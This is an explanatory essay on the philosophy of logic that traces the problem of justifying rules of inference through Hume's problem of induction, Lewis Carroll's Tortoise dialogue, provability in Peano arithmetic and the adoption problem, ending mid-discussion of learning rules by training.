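# Justifying Rules of Inference: From Lewis Carroll's Tortoise to Löb's Theorem and Self-Trusting Agents

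## Rules, premises and what a missing justification can mean

A rule of inference permits a reasoner to move from some statements to another. The best known is modus ponens, which permits the move from P and "if P then Q" to Q. Everybody who reasons uses it. The problem of justifying rules of inference, which belongs to epistemology and the philosophy of logic, is to explain what gives a reasoner the right to use them. This is difficult because an argument for a rule has to get from its premises to its conclusion, and for the most basic rules it seems to do so by using the same rule it is meant to justify.

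Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford and wrote the Alice books, presented one form of the difficulty in a short dialogue in 1895. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who work on the theory of artificial agents, showed in 2013 that this limit causes problems for an agent that acts only on what it can prove. A very small theory is enough to introduce the logical vocabulary needed to follow this work.

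### A small theory

Take the following statements as given, and allow modus ponens as the only rule:

- 0 is even.
- If 0 is even, then 2 is even.
- If 2 is even, then 4 is even.

A premise is a statement that an argument starts from. An axiom is a premise that a theory takes as given in all its arguments, so the statements on the list are axioms. A theory is a set of axioms together with rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or comes from earlier lines by a rule. The proof that 4 is even has five lines: the first two axioms, then "2 is even" by modus ponens, then the last axiom, then "4 is even" by modus ponens.

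Axioms and rules have different roles here. If we remove modus ponens and keep the axioms, we can no longer prove that 4 is even, although every statement on the list is still true.

A theory is consistent if there is no statement such that the theory proves both it and its negation. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can prove many false statements. If we change the last axiom to "if 2 is even, then 3 is even", for example, the theory proves that 3 is even, which is false, so it is unsound. It is still consistent, because it does not prove "3 is not even". Adding "3 is not even" as an axiom would make it inconsistent. That is much worse than a single mistake, because in standard logic an inconsistent system proves every statement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia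 of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out.

The usual way to make a theory sound is to start from true axioms and use only rules that never lead from truths to a falsehood. Some tempting rules fail this test. One is the rule that infers P from "if P then Q" and Q. It is true that 6 is even, and that if 6 is divisible by 4 then 6 is even, but the rule would have us conclude that 6 is divisible by 4, which is false. Modus ponens passes the test. The natural way to show this is to suppose that P and "if P then Q" are both true, and conclude that Q is true. But that last step itself uses modus ponens. The reasoning is correct, but someone who doubted modus ponens would have no reason to accept the argument.

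### Arithmetic about its own proofs

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms specify how "the next number", addition and multiplication work, and they include the principle of mathematical induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There are infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property the language can express, but a machine can check whether a given sentence is one of them, and therefore whether a given list of sentences is a proof in PA.

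Kurt Gödel used this fact in 1931 to express statements about proofs in a theory of numbers. First, every symbol gets a number. For example, "0" might get 1 and "=" might get 2, so the sentence "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1. One way to turn a sequence into a single number is to use its members as exponents of successive primes, which here gives 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Since every number has only one factorisation into primes, anyone who knows the code can recover the sentence from 90. A proof is a sequence of sentences, so the same method gives each proof a number too. Many other codes would work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, the essential requirement is that the coding be a purely mechanical routine.

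After the coding, "this list of sentences is a proof of that sentence" corresponds to a relation between two numbers, x and y. The relation is of the same general sort as "x divides y", though far longer to write out, and PA can settle every particular case of it. Putting "there is a number x such that" in front gives the provability predicate, a formula that is true of y exactly when the sentence with number y has a proof. Logicians abbreviate it with a box, writing □φ for "there is a proof of φ in the theory". Strictly speaking, □φ is a statement about numbers and concerns proofs only through the code.

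The sentence "not □(0 = 1)" expresses PA's consistency in PA's own language. No single sentence of that language expresses PA's soundness, the claim that everything PA proves is true, because Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic picks out all and only the true sentences of arithmetic. The language does contain a sentence "if □φ, then φ" for each sentence φ, and together these make up the soundness schema. Löb's theorem determines which of them PA can prove.

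"Unprovable" always means unprovable in a particular theory. A sentence that has no proof in one theory has a trivial proof in any theory that takes it as an axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a theory's inability to prove its own consistency does not stop people from establishing it by some other kind of conclusive argument. People can do this for many theories.

### Where a chain of reasons can end

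Outside formal systems, people ask for reasons, and then for reasons for those reasons. Diogenes Laertius credited five sceptical "modes" to the ancient philosopher Agrippa and his school, and *The Regress Problem* singles out three of them. The chain of reasons either goes on forever (infinite regress), stops at something for which nobody has given a reason (hypothesis), or returns to where it started (circularity).

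Each of these has modern defenders. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without support from others, and that the rest of what we know depends on them. Coherentists such as Laurence BonJour hold that a whole system of beliefs is justified by how well it fits together, and that a single belief is justified as part of that system. They therefore reject the idea that justification runs in a line from one belief to the next. Infinitists accept that the chain of reasons never ends.

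Infinitism has generally been the least well received position, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* illustrates why with an analogy. Anne has no sugar and borrows a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Anne now has a bag of sugar and nobody is a bag short. If each belief borrows its justification from the next, the justification likewise seems to come from nowhere. Peter Klein, an infinitist, denies that reasons work this way. On Klein's view, one statement may be a reason for another simply because it makes the other sufficiently probable, whatever further support the first statement has. This reply is only as good as its account of reasons, but it shows that the objection needs the premise that justification is borrowed.

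Endlessness is not a defect in itself either. Every natural number has a successor, and few people have found that infinite series worrying. Ricki Bliss, writing about chains in which each thing depends for its existence on the next, argues that such a chain explains the existence of every member and leaves unexplained only why there are any such things at all. Whether the regress is vicious therefore depends on what we want explained. Something similar seems to hold for reasons. A chain may provide a reason for each of its members without justifying the chain as a whole.

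Rules make the situation harder, because moving from a reason to the claim it supports requires a rule. A foundationalist with a stock of perfectly secure statements would still have to explain what permits anyone to conclude anything from them. David Hume raised this problem against Descartes in *Of the Academical or Sceptical Philosophy*. Descartes wanted to doubt all our faculties until a chain of reasoning from some certain principle had shown that they could be trusted. Hume replied that even if there were such a principle, we could not advance a step beyond it without using the faculties we had agreed to doubt.

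### Hume's problem of induction

Hume also gave the model case of a missing justification, first in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and then more briefly in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). His example in the *Enquiry* is bread. The bread I ate before nourished me, and I expect the next loaf that looks the same to nourish me too. Hume allows that people draw this conclusion, and even that they may draw it justly, but he asks what reasoning leads from the first statement to the second.

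Adding the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones would bridge the gap. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this premise the Uniformity Principle and divides Hume's argument against it into two branches. A demonstrative argument for the principle would have to show that denying it is a contradiction, but we can conceive without contradiction of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt. The alternative is to argue from experience that nature will continue to be uniform because it has been so far. That argument is circular because it already relies on the past as a guide to the future.

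The conclusion that inductive inferences are unjustified needs a further premise, which Henderson states separately, that an inference with no chain of reasoning behind it is not justified. Some philosophers reject this premise. P. F. Strawson thought that asking whether induction in general is reasonable is like asking whether the law of the land is legal, because there is no further standard to appeal to. BonJour objects that this answers the wrong question, because we wanted a reason to think that the conclusions of inductive inferences are likely to be true, and conformity to our usual standards does not provide one.

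The dispute continues. Gerhard Schurz (2023), in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, defended a justification that starts from the track records of competing prediction methods. Colin Howson had earlier proposed that Bayesian conditionalisation, a rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, supplies the missing logic. Chloé de Canson (2025) examined that proposal in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume’s Problem* and concluded that it fails by its own standards.

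Hume's doubt doesn't stop people from expecting bread to nourish them. He anticipated the objection that this practice refutes the doubt, and replied, "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point", but as a philosopher he wanted to learn the foundation of the inference. A child who has burnt a finger on a candle avoids candles afterwards, and it would be absurd to credit the child with an argument that the learned cannot find. Hume's explanation is that custom, a kind of instinct, carries the mind from past cases to new ones, whether or not an argument is available.

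### Unmet demands and performance failures

Hume's contrast between the agent and the philosopher suggests that a justification can be missing in different ways. An unmet demand for proof is a request for justification that goes unanswered without making the agent act any worse. A performance failure occurs when an agent achieves its goals less well because it lacks a proof.

A ferry captain can face both an unmet demand and a performance failure. Suppose the captain steers by a compass, and a passenger, following Hume, asks what reason there is to think the needle will point north today as it did yesterday. The captain cites all the previous crossings, the passenger explains why they don't justify the prediction, and the captain has no further answer. The demand is unmet, but the ferry still arrives on time. The next morning, the captain may not sail because company rules require an inspector's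 certificate on board and the inspector is ill. The ferry is seaworthy, but the passengers stay on the quay. This is a performance failure, and it comes from the captain's criterion of action, the condition that must hold before an agent performs an action.

The word "because" in the definition excludes losses that have another cause. A gambler who bets on red after every run of black has no justification for the rule, but he loses money because the rule is bad. A proof that the rule works would not help him, and none could exist. To test whether a missing proof causes the harm, one has to keep the rule and the world fixed, supply the proof, and see whether the agent does better. The agent does better with the certificate, but not with an answer to Hume. Where no proof can exist, the test has to leave the proof missing and change what the agent requires before it acts.

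Some demands for justification are clearly useful. Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, observes that even where the rules are certain, we make mistakes in applying them, so every piece of reasoning needs a second judgment as a check on the first. An accountant who adds up a column twice catches errors that way. Because the check can fail, its result helps the accountant decide whether to rely on the total. The captain's certificate is worth having for the same reason. On most days it keeps unsafe boats in harbour, and one lost crossing does not show that the company should abolish it.

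How much proof to require before acting then depends partly on the possible losses. Hans Reichenbach, who accepted Hume's argument, compared our position to that of a fisherman in unexplored waters. Nobody knows whether there are fish there, but a fisherman who wants a catch should cast his net. Marc Lange objects, Henderson reports, that the comparison assumes that trying has no downside. When a wrong step could do serious harm, it may be sensible to wait for better grounds, provided that they can be had.

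If no justification can be had, an agent that waits for one will never act. Hume imagined this case too, in discussing the Pyrrhonians, ancient sceptics who suspended judgment on everything. If their principles took hold universally and steadily, he wrote, "all action would immediately cease", and people would remain in a lethargy until they died of hunger. Hume thought there was little danger of this because human nature is too strong for the principles. His reassurance depends on human instincts, so it does not extend to an agent whose designer has made proof the only route to action. For such an agent, we have to work out which proofs it needs and whether they exist.

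## Carroll's dialogue: writing the rule down as a premise

An agent can have every statement it asks for and still fail to draw a conclusion. Carroll described such an agent in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, which takes up three pages of the journal *Mind*. The story starts from a joke about the ancient philosopher Zeno, who argued that Achilles could never overtake a tortoise with a head start. Carroll's Achilles has overtaken the Tortoise and is sitting on its back. The Tortoise then offers him another race-course, one that most people think they can finish in two or three steps.

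### The dialogue

The new course is a piece of reasoning from the first proposition of Euclid's *Elements*. Slightly modernised, it has two premises and a conclusion:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles agrees that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise then gets him to imagine two readers who have not accepted Z. One grants that Z follows from A and B but doubts A and B themselves. The other accepts A and B but does not accept what Carroll calls the Hypothetical:

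- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

Achilles thinks that both readers had better take up football, but he agrees with the Tortoise that neither is "as yet under any logical necessity to accept Z". This is his mistake. If a reader who has not accepted C need not accept Z, then accepting A and B is not enough to commit a reader to Z, and the same reasoning will apply to accepting A, B and C.

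The Tortoise now asks Achilles to treat it as the reader who doubts C, and to force it, logically, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept C, and it does so as soon as he has written C in his notebook. It still does not accept Z, because there is another hypothetical whose truth it might have failed to see:

- (D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts D as well, and Achilles declares the race over. The Tortoise asks what would happen if it still refused Z. Achilles replies that Logic would take it by the throat and tell it that, having accepted A, B, C and D, it has no choice but to accept Z. The Tortoise has him write that down too, as E. When the narrator passes by some months later, the notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

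| The Tortoise has accepted | It has not yet accepted | Achilles adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | C, Z | C |
| A, B, C | D, Z | D |
| A, B, C, D | E, Z | E |

The Tortoise never denies Z or gives a reason to doubt it. It grants every hypothetical without argument once Achilles has written it down, but it never makes an inference.

### What the hypotheticals add

In modern notation, A is a general statement about any x, y and z: if x equals z and y equals z, then x equals y. B is about particular lines: side a equals the base c, and side b equals c. If we substitute a, b and c for x, y and z in A, then A and B together give Z. C is therefore a truth of first-order logic, the logic of words such as "all", "some", "and" and "if". It would remain true whatever relation "equals" stood for. A truth table does not show this, because it treats A, B and Z as unanalysed sentences and so includes a row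 in which A and B are true and Z is false.

D is a propositional tautology, meaning that it is true in every row of its truth table. It could be false only if A, B and C were true and Z false, but C is false whenever A and B are true and Z is false. The same argument covers E and all later hypotheticals, because they also have A, B and C among their conditions. Marion and Okada point out in *Making Rules Explicit and Following Them* that D is modus ponens in the form of a statement. Philosophers, including Carlotta Pavese, often discuss a shorter version of the dialogue whose premises are P and "if P then Q". In that version, even the first hypothetical is a tautology.

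A statement adds information when it rules out some possibility that the earlier statements left open. None of the hypotheticals does this. Every situation in which A and B are true is already one in which C, D, E and Z are true, so after a thousand and one entries the notebook describes the triangle no more fully than after two. (The soundness statements for PA are different, since adding them to PA can make new theorems provable.)

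C does make one difference, by changing which rules a reasoner needs. Getting from A and B to Z requires a rule for applying a general statement to a particular case. Someone who lacks that rule but has C can join A and B with "and" and reach Z by modus ponens. Adding D doesn't help in this way, because using D also takes modus ponens, and anyone who has modus ponens could have used C.

Without modus ponens, the small theory of even numbers could not prove that 4 is even. In any system with no rules, every line of a proof has to be an axiom, so the only theorems are the axioms. Adding C or D as an axiom adds only that hypothetical to the theorems. Even if Achilles could add all infinitely many hypotheticals, Z would not be a theorem, because Z is not one of them. He could add Z itself, but then the Tortoise would be accepting Z as another premise, not because it follows from A and B.

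Although a logic needs rules, it doesn't need axioms. Gerhard Gentzen's systems of natural deduction, from the 1930s, replace axioms with rules and can still prove a great deal. For example, we can assume P, note that P follows from that assumption, and conclude "if P then P", which no longer depends on the assumption.

### The deduction theorem

Logicians constantly turn rules into hypotheticals and back again, so it may seem strange that Achilles gets nowhere by doing so. By the deduction theorem, if we can derive Q from P together with some other assumptions, we can derive "if P then Q" from those other assumptions alone. Since Z is derivable from A and B, applying the theorem twice gives a proof, from no assumptions, of "if A, then if B then Z", which is C in a slightly different form. Modus ponens takes us from the hypothetical back to the derivation. Marion and Okada, borrowing a term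 from Stewart Shapiro, call such correspondences transfer principles.

The theorem holds because of the rules a system has. To prove it, we go through the derivation of Q from P line by line and show that each line is still derivable with "if P then" in front of it. The important case is a line R that came by modus ponens from S and "if S then R". By this stage we already have P → S and P → (S → R), where the arrow stands for "if ... then". Standard systems have the axiom

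(P → (S → R)) → ((P → S) → (P → R)),

and using modus ponens twice on it gives P → R. Without modus ponens this step fails. In a system with no rules at all, the theorem is simply false: we can derive P from P in one line, but "if P then P" is not a theorem unless somebody has made it an axiom.

So Achilles can get only hypotheticals from the deduction theorem, and the Tortoise grants him those anyway. To get from a hypothetical to Z, he needs modus ponens.

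### Carroll's own purpose

From 1892 Carroll argued by letter about hypotheticals with John Cook Wilson, the professor of logic at Oxford, who believed that they were not propositions, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis Carroll* recounts. In 1894 Carroll published a puzzle from that dispute in *Mind*, with a note urging logicians to agree on "what Hypotheticals are, and how they ought to be treated". Moktefi and Abeles's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (2016) places the dialogue within Carroll's work on hypotheticals. It also reprints his letters to George Frederick Stout, the editor of *Mind*, which are the only known source in which he commented on the dialogue and its purpose.

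Logicians answered the 1894 puzzle at once, but nobody replied to the dialogue while Carroll was alive. Philosophers have since written about it a great deal. For example, W. V. O. Quine used it against the idea that logic is true by convention, and Saul Kripke used it against the idea that we could adopt a logic. Moktefi and Abeles report that the dialogue still has no accepted resolution after more than 120 years.

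### A rule is not a premise

The most common diagnosis is that Achilles treats a rule as if it were a premise. Gilbert Ryle held that the principle we follow in drawing a conclusion is not one of the premises. Bertrand Russell had already distinguished in 1903 between implication, which can hold between statements that nobody asserts, and inference, in which someone asserts the premises and therefore asserts the conclusion. Marion and Okada argue that the regress disappears once we distinguish implication from inference. *Logic, Language, and Calculus* (2020) gives the same diagnosis in terms of two languages. Modus ponens belongs to the metalanguage, in which we describe what a system permits, and it lets us detach Q and use it on its own. Writing the corresponding formula in the system's own language doesn't let us do this.

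Bernard Bolzano, a philosopher and mathematician in Prague, published an argument very similar to Carroll's in 1837, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Carroll with being the first to see that treating the rule as a premise leads to a regress. Kappes (2024) reconstructs Bolzano's argument in *Bolzano's Tortoise and a loophole for Achilles*. Bolzano was asking about the complete ground of a truth, meaning all the truths because of which it holds. For example, that it is raining seems to be a complete ground of the truth that it is raining or snowing. But the second truth would not follow from the first if the rule leading from P to "P or Q" were incorrect, so perhaps we should count the correctness of the rule as part of the ground. If we do, we have a longer list of truths, and another rule leads from that list to the conclusion. By the same reasoning, we should add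 that rule too, and so on. Bolzano thought it absurd that infinitely many rules should belong to the ground. Kappes adds as a reason that each stage of the list can ground the conclusion only with the help of the next, so the conclusion never gets grounded.

The regress arises for anyone who thinks that premises support a conclusion only when they include a statement of the link between them and the conclusion. It does not depend on the Tortoise's stubbornness, because nobody in Bolzano's version refuses to accept anything.

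Even if a rule is not a premise, we may want to know what makes it a good rule. In an email about the dialogue, Rapaport (2010) discussed a paper by a philosopher named Wisdom, who concluded that further arguments cannot justify modus ponens. Wisdom thought we have to appeal to truth tables, which show that the rule never leads from truths to a falsehood. This would not persuade the Tortoise, who would no doubt ask Achilles to write "modus ponens never leads from truths to a falsehood" in the notebook and still refuse to accept the conclusion.

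The test for a performance failure was to supply the missing proof, and Achilles in effect runs it a thousand and one times. Every hypothetical he supplies is provable, and the Tortoise accepts each one, but it gets no closer to concluding Z, that the two sides are equal. It makes no progress because it requires itself to grant another hypothetical before each inference. If it dropped that requirement and used the rule, it would reach Z immediately. An ordinary reader of Euclid does this without needing an answer to the Tortoise.

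### Knowing how to infer

In a passage that *Ryle's Lewis Carroll Argument* (2012) reproduces, Ryle replaced the Tortoise with a cooperative pupil, who understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher explains that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil learns this too, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. Ryle wrote that the pupil "considers reasons, but he fails to reason". He also concluded that knowing a rule of inference is knowing how to do something, and that we show this knowledge by inferring correctly, whether or not we can state the rule.

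This has some historical support. Marion and Okada describe how Socrates, in Plato's *Lesser Hippias*, gets Hippias to admit that the person best able to tell the truth about arithmetic is also best able to lie about it. Socrates repeats the point for geometry and astronomy, then proposes that it holds for every science and challenges Hippias to find an exception. When Hippias cannot think of one, Socrates treats the general claim as agreed. Aristotle wrote down the rule for this kind of exchange only later, in his *Topics*, so Socrates and Hippias were evidently following it before anyone had stated it.

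In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), Peter Winch extended the lesson beyond logic. He argued that learning to infer means learning to do something, and that no further set of rules can sum up how to apply the rules of a human activity. If a cook reads a recipe and does nothing, for example, adding the line "now carry out the steps above" will not help. Winch's argument seems right, but it leaves open how much of an activity we can put into words. A recipe may be very detailed, and the regress shows only that the cook must at some point act on an instruction without first needing another one.

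If statements alone do not produce an inference, something else must. Simon Blackburn held that there is always an extra element, such as a desire or a habit, that is "not under the control of fact and reason". Hume gave a similar explanation of why we expect bread to nourish us. Engel, in *La logique peut-elle mouvoir l'esprit?*, accepted the Humean conclusion that no norm can move the mind by itself, but denied that this takes away modus ponens's authority over how we ought to reason. Engel also objected to Blackburn that a habit would explain why we draw the conclusion but not what justifies us in drawing it. This objection is fair, because a gambler's habits also produce beliefs without justifying them.

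Some philosophers go further than Ryle and say that knowing modus ponens is a favourable attitude towards drawing certain conclusions from certain premises, not knowledge of any truth. This view is called logical expressivism, and one argument for it is that only expressivism can avoid Carroll's regress. Corine Besson rejects the argument in *Logical expressivism and Carroll's Regress* and defends the view that knowing a logical principle is a cognitive state. The dialogue does not settle the matter. The Tortoise shows that one can accept a statement of the rule without being disposed to use it, but a competent reasoner might well have both the knowledge and the disposition.

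### Doubts about logical consequence

These readings all assume that Z follows from A and B. Crawford, in *Carroll's Regress and Strict Monism*, reads Carroll as doubting even that. On this reading, the Tortoise wants Achilles to explain what makes a conclusion follow from premises, but Achilles can offer only the regress, which Crawford considers vicious and circular. Crawford takes Carroll to conclude that the idea of logical consequence is incoherent because nobody can explain it.

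An obvious difficulty is that if nothing follows from anything, the conclusion of this argument doesn't follow either. Crawford replies that the doubt spreads until we can no longer speak of statements as having different meanings, a position close to Michael Della Rocca's strict monism about meaning. But if A, B and Z do not differ in meaning, the Tortoise cannot accept A and B but not Z, and there is no dialogue left to interpret. The argument also needs the premise that a relation we cannot explain is incoherent, which those who think explanations have to stop somewhere will reject.

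The reading fits badly with Carroll's letters if it is meant as an account of what he believed. A month before he died, he wrote to Dugald Stewart, whose manuscript he was criticising, that logic fascinated him for "its absolute certainty".

### Premises that cite themselves

Each hypothetical in the dialogue links Z to the statements already on the list and leaves itself out. The Tortoise can therefore always ask for another that includes the latest addition. Simchen (2023), in *Rules and Self-Citation*, proposes to stop this by replacing C with a statement that mentions itself:

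- (C′) If A and B and C′ are true, Z must be true.

Suppose the Tortoise accepts A, B and C′, and then objects that it hasn't yet granted the hypothetical leading from all three to Z. That hypothetical is C′, which it has already accepted, so it has no further premise to ask for.

Statements of this form can be used to prove anything, as in a paradox named after the logician Haskell Curry. Let K be the statement "if A and B and K are true, the moon is made of green cheese". Assume A, B and K. Since K is a conditional and all its conditions hold, the moon is made of green cheese. This shows that if A and B and K are true, the moon is made of green cheese, which is K itself. So we have proved K without assuming anything. Given A and B, it follows that the moon is made of green cheese. The Tortoise could therefore reasonably refuse to allow such statements in the notebook.

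Simchen's repair is to use two premises, each of which cites the other:

- (C₁) If A and B and C₂ are true, Z must be true.
- (C₂) If A and B and C₁ are true, Z must be true.

The green cheese argument does not work for a pair like this. If A and B are true and the moon is not made of cheese, one member of the corresponding pair can be true and the other false without contradiction. Simchen argues that the Tortoise can't accept C₁ or C₂ even so, because if it doesn't accept that Z follows from all four premises, it can't accept that Z follows from only three of them. This reasoning is valid, but it assumes that the Tortoise makes an inference. The Tortoise has to see that whatever follows from some premises also follows when we add more, and apply this to the case at hand. The original C′ did not need this assumption, because the statement the Tortoise refused there was the same one it had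 accepted.

Kappes proposes similar "loopy" premises in reply to both Bolzano and Carroll, and defends some of the statements that resemble Curry's. Since Z follows from A and B, it also follows from A and B together with any other premise, including C′. So C′ seems to be true, whereas K does not. Kappes grants that we would need a principled way to separate the good cases from the bad. The natural test is whether the conclusion follows from the other premises alone, but someone who can apply that test to A and B already knows that Z follows from them and doesn't need C′.

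Even if we solve the paradox, C′ is still only one more statement. Adding it to a system with no rules makes C′ a theorem but leaves Z unproved. The list has stopped growing and the Tortoise has lost its excuse for withholding Z, but it still has not inferred Z. Simchen accepts that the Tortoise still fails to draw the conclusion, but thinks this failure poses no threat to rules, though it may be an interesting fact about the Tortoise's psychology.

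Followers of Ryle would say that the Tortoise accepts C′ as true without accepting it as a guide to what it does. Simchen finds this distinction mysterious. To accept that a ship bears a certain name is to treat it as having that name, and likewise, to accept that a licence is in force is to treat the behaviour as licensed. This is a good reply about permission, but having permission to do something doesn't compel anyone to do it. Someone with a valid driving licence may leave the car in the garage, and the Tortoise could agree that it is entitled to infer Z and still not infer it. Achilles had undertaken to force the Tortoise to make the inference, but he couldn't do so by writing anything in the notebook.

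## Adopting a rule: why accepting a principle is not enough to start using it

Achilles gave the Tortoise one hypothetical after another about a single triangle. It might seem better to give a reasoner one general principle that covers every case and let them start inferring by it. Philosophers say that someone adopts a rule when they come to infer by it because they have accepted a statement of it. Two influential accounts of logic seem to require that people can do this.

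### Quine's argument against conventions

Conventionalists, such as Rudolf Carnap, held that the truths of logic are true because of how we have decided to use words. This would explain why we can know them without observation and why no observation refutes them. In *Truth by Convention* (1936), Quine objected that there are infinitely many logical truths, so nobody can decide on them one by one. The conventions have to be general, and someone has to work out what they imply in particular cases.

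One of Quine's sample conventions is, in effect, that for any sentences p and q, if "p" and "if p then q" are true, then "q" is true. Suppose that "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the streets are wet" are both true. We first apply the convention to these sentences and learn that if they are both true, then "the streets are wet" is true. This step uses universal instantiation, the rule for inferring an instance from a general statement. We then note that they are both true and conclude that "the streets are wet" is true. This step uses modus ponens, the rule that the convention was meant to establish. As Quine put it, "logic is needed for inferring logic from the conventions", and a further convention permitting these steps would itself have to be applied.

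Quine saw a possible solution, which Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) describe in *How to Adopt a Logic*. People might adopt conventions "through behaviour" and put them into words only later. But Quine thought it would be difficult to distinguish this behaviour from that of people who simply hold firm beliefs, and that calling it a convention would therefore explain nothing.

In 1951 Quine proposed instead that logical laws are hypotheses, like the laws of physics, and that we keep them because the whole system of our beliefs copes well with experience. On his view, we could therefore give them up. He mentioned a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by dropping the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement of the form "P or not P" is true.

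In lectures in 1974, one of which was published as *The Question of Logic* (2024), Kripke replied that Quine's objection to conventions applies equally to hypotheses. A hypothesis is useful in science because we can deduce predictions from it, but we need logic to deduce anything from a logical law.

### Harry and the raven

Kripke illustrated the difficulty with a person who does not see that a general statement implies its instances. Romina Padró calls this person Harry. She named the difficulty the adoption problem in a 2015 dissertation and developed it in *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic* (2023), published under the name Birman.

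Harry believes us when we tell him that all ravens are black. There is a raven in a dark, locked room, and he cannot say what colour it is. We therefore teach him the principle that every universal statement implies each of its instances, which he accepts on trust. He also agrees that "all ravens are black" is a universal statement and that "this raven is black" is one of its instances. When we ask him about the raven again, he is still not sure what colour it is.

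Harry is more like Ryle's cooperative pupil than like the Tortoise, since he is trying to get the right answer. If he can use modus ponens, we can help him by saying, "If all ravens are black, this raven is black." But this premise covers only one raven, and he would need another premise for the next raven. The general principle was supposed to make such premises unnecessary.

Harry does worse than other people because he lacks a rule, not because he lacks a proof, so this is not a performance failure in the sense defined earlier. Proving the principle to him would not help, since he already accepts it.

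Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, present the argument as four claims that cannot all be true. In simplified form, they are:

- **Rationality.** To adopt a rule rationally, people must be unable to infer by it beforehand, and must begin to do so in virtue of accepting a statement of it.
- **Inference dependence.** Accepting the statement can have this effect only if they use it as a premise, infer what it implies for the case at hand, and then draw the conclusion that it permits.
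- **Fundamentality.** For some rules, inferring what the statement implies for the case at hand already takes the same rule.
- **Logical choice.** People can rationally adopt any logical rule.

To use the principle as a premise, Harry would have to reason that all universal statements imply their instances, that "all ravens are black" is a universal statement, and that "all ravens are black" therefore implies its instances. This reasoning uses universal instantiation, which he cannot do. If he could, he would not have needed to adopt the rule. So the first three claims imply that nobody can adopt universal instantiation, which contradicts the fourth.

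Birman's argument concerns only whether accepting a statement of a rule can give someone a new way of inferring. Birman does not deny that people learn to reason, or that a blow to the head might leave Harry able to instantiate.

### Which rules nobody can adopt

The argument also works for modus ponens. Fiore (2022), in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*, goes through it line by line. Suppose that Harry can now instantiate general statements but has never used modus ponens. He accepts "it is night" and "if it is night, it is dark", and we give him the rule as an instruction:

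1. Whenever you accept a conditional and also accept its first half, accept its second half.
2. If you accept "it is night" and "if it is night, it is dark", accept "it is dark". (From 1, by universal instantiation.)
3. You accept "it is night" and "if it is night, it is dark".
4. Accept "it is dark". (From 2 and 3, by modus ponens.)

Harry gets as far as line 3. He cannot reach line 4 without the rule he is trying to adopt.

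Finn, in *The Adoption Problem and Anti-Exceptionalism about Logic*, explains why universal instantiation and modus ponens cause trouble. A rule of inference is general, because it covers every case of some kind, and conditional, because it has the form "if you have such a case, infer this". To apply any rule, we therefore have to instantiate something general and then infer the second half of a conditional from the first. Universal instantiation is the rule for the first step and modus ponens is the rule for the second, so we need both to apply every rule, including these two. Finn calls them self-governing.

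Most rules can be adopted by someone who does not already use them. Fiore imagines Carrie, who can use both universal instantiation and modus ponens but has never inferred "P or Q" from P. After working through a truth table, she accepts a general instruction: for any x and y, if you accept x, accept "x or y". We then ask her whether her name is Carrie or 0 = 1. By universal instantiation, she concludes that if she accepts "my name is Carrie", she should accept "my name is Carrie or 0 = 1". She does accept that her name is Carrie, so by modus ponens she accepts the longer statement. She has adopted the rule without needing it beforehand.

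Nine-year-old Carrie could likewise adopt, on her teacher's authority, the rule that anything follows from a contradiction, while still feeling that something is wrong with it. Fiore uses this case against Kripke, who held that, whether we are setting up a formal system or doing anything else, "One can only reason as we always did". Carrie has changed how she reasons by accepting a principle and drawing its consequences, even though her intuitions have stayed the same.

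The rule for inferring "P and Q" from the separate premises P and Q is a borderline case. Kripke thought it might be unadoptable too. To follow the instruction "if you accept x and you accept y, accept 'x and y'", one seemingly has to join "I accept x" and "I accept y" into a single statement with "and", which is the step one was supposed to learn from the rule. Cohnitz and Nicolai reply that this depends on how we read the first "and". If it only separates two conditions in a list, nobody has to join them and the problem disappears.

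Much of the debate about changing our logic is about dropping rules rather than adding them. Intuitionists want people to stop using the law of excluded middle, and Cohnitz and Nicolai point out that someone who only drops a rule has nothing to adopt. They also note that nothing can usefully be added to classical propositional logic, because it already proves every tautology, and adding any other form of statement as a law would let us derive everything. Harry's predicament therefore has little to do with most actual proposals to revise logic.

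### Learning a rule by training

One can resist the argument by rejecting the demand that Harry begin to infer in virtue of his acceptance alone. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, treat inference as a skill, as Ryle did, and draw on psychologists' findings about skills. An old mechanical calculator adds by a rule built into its mechanism, although no part of it contains a statement of the rule. Devitt and Roberts think the rules governing human inference are probably like this.

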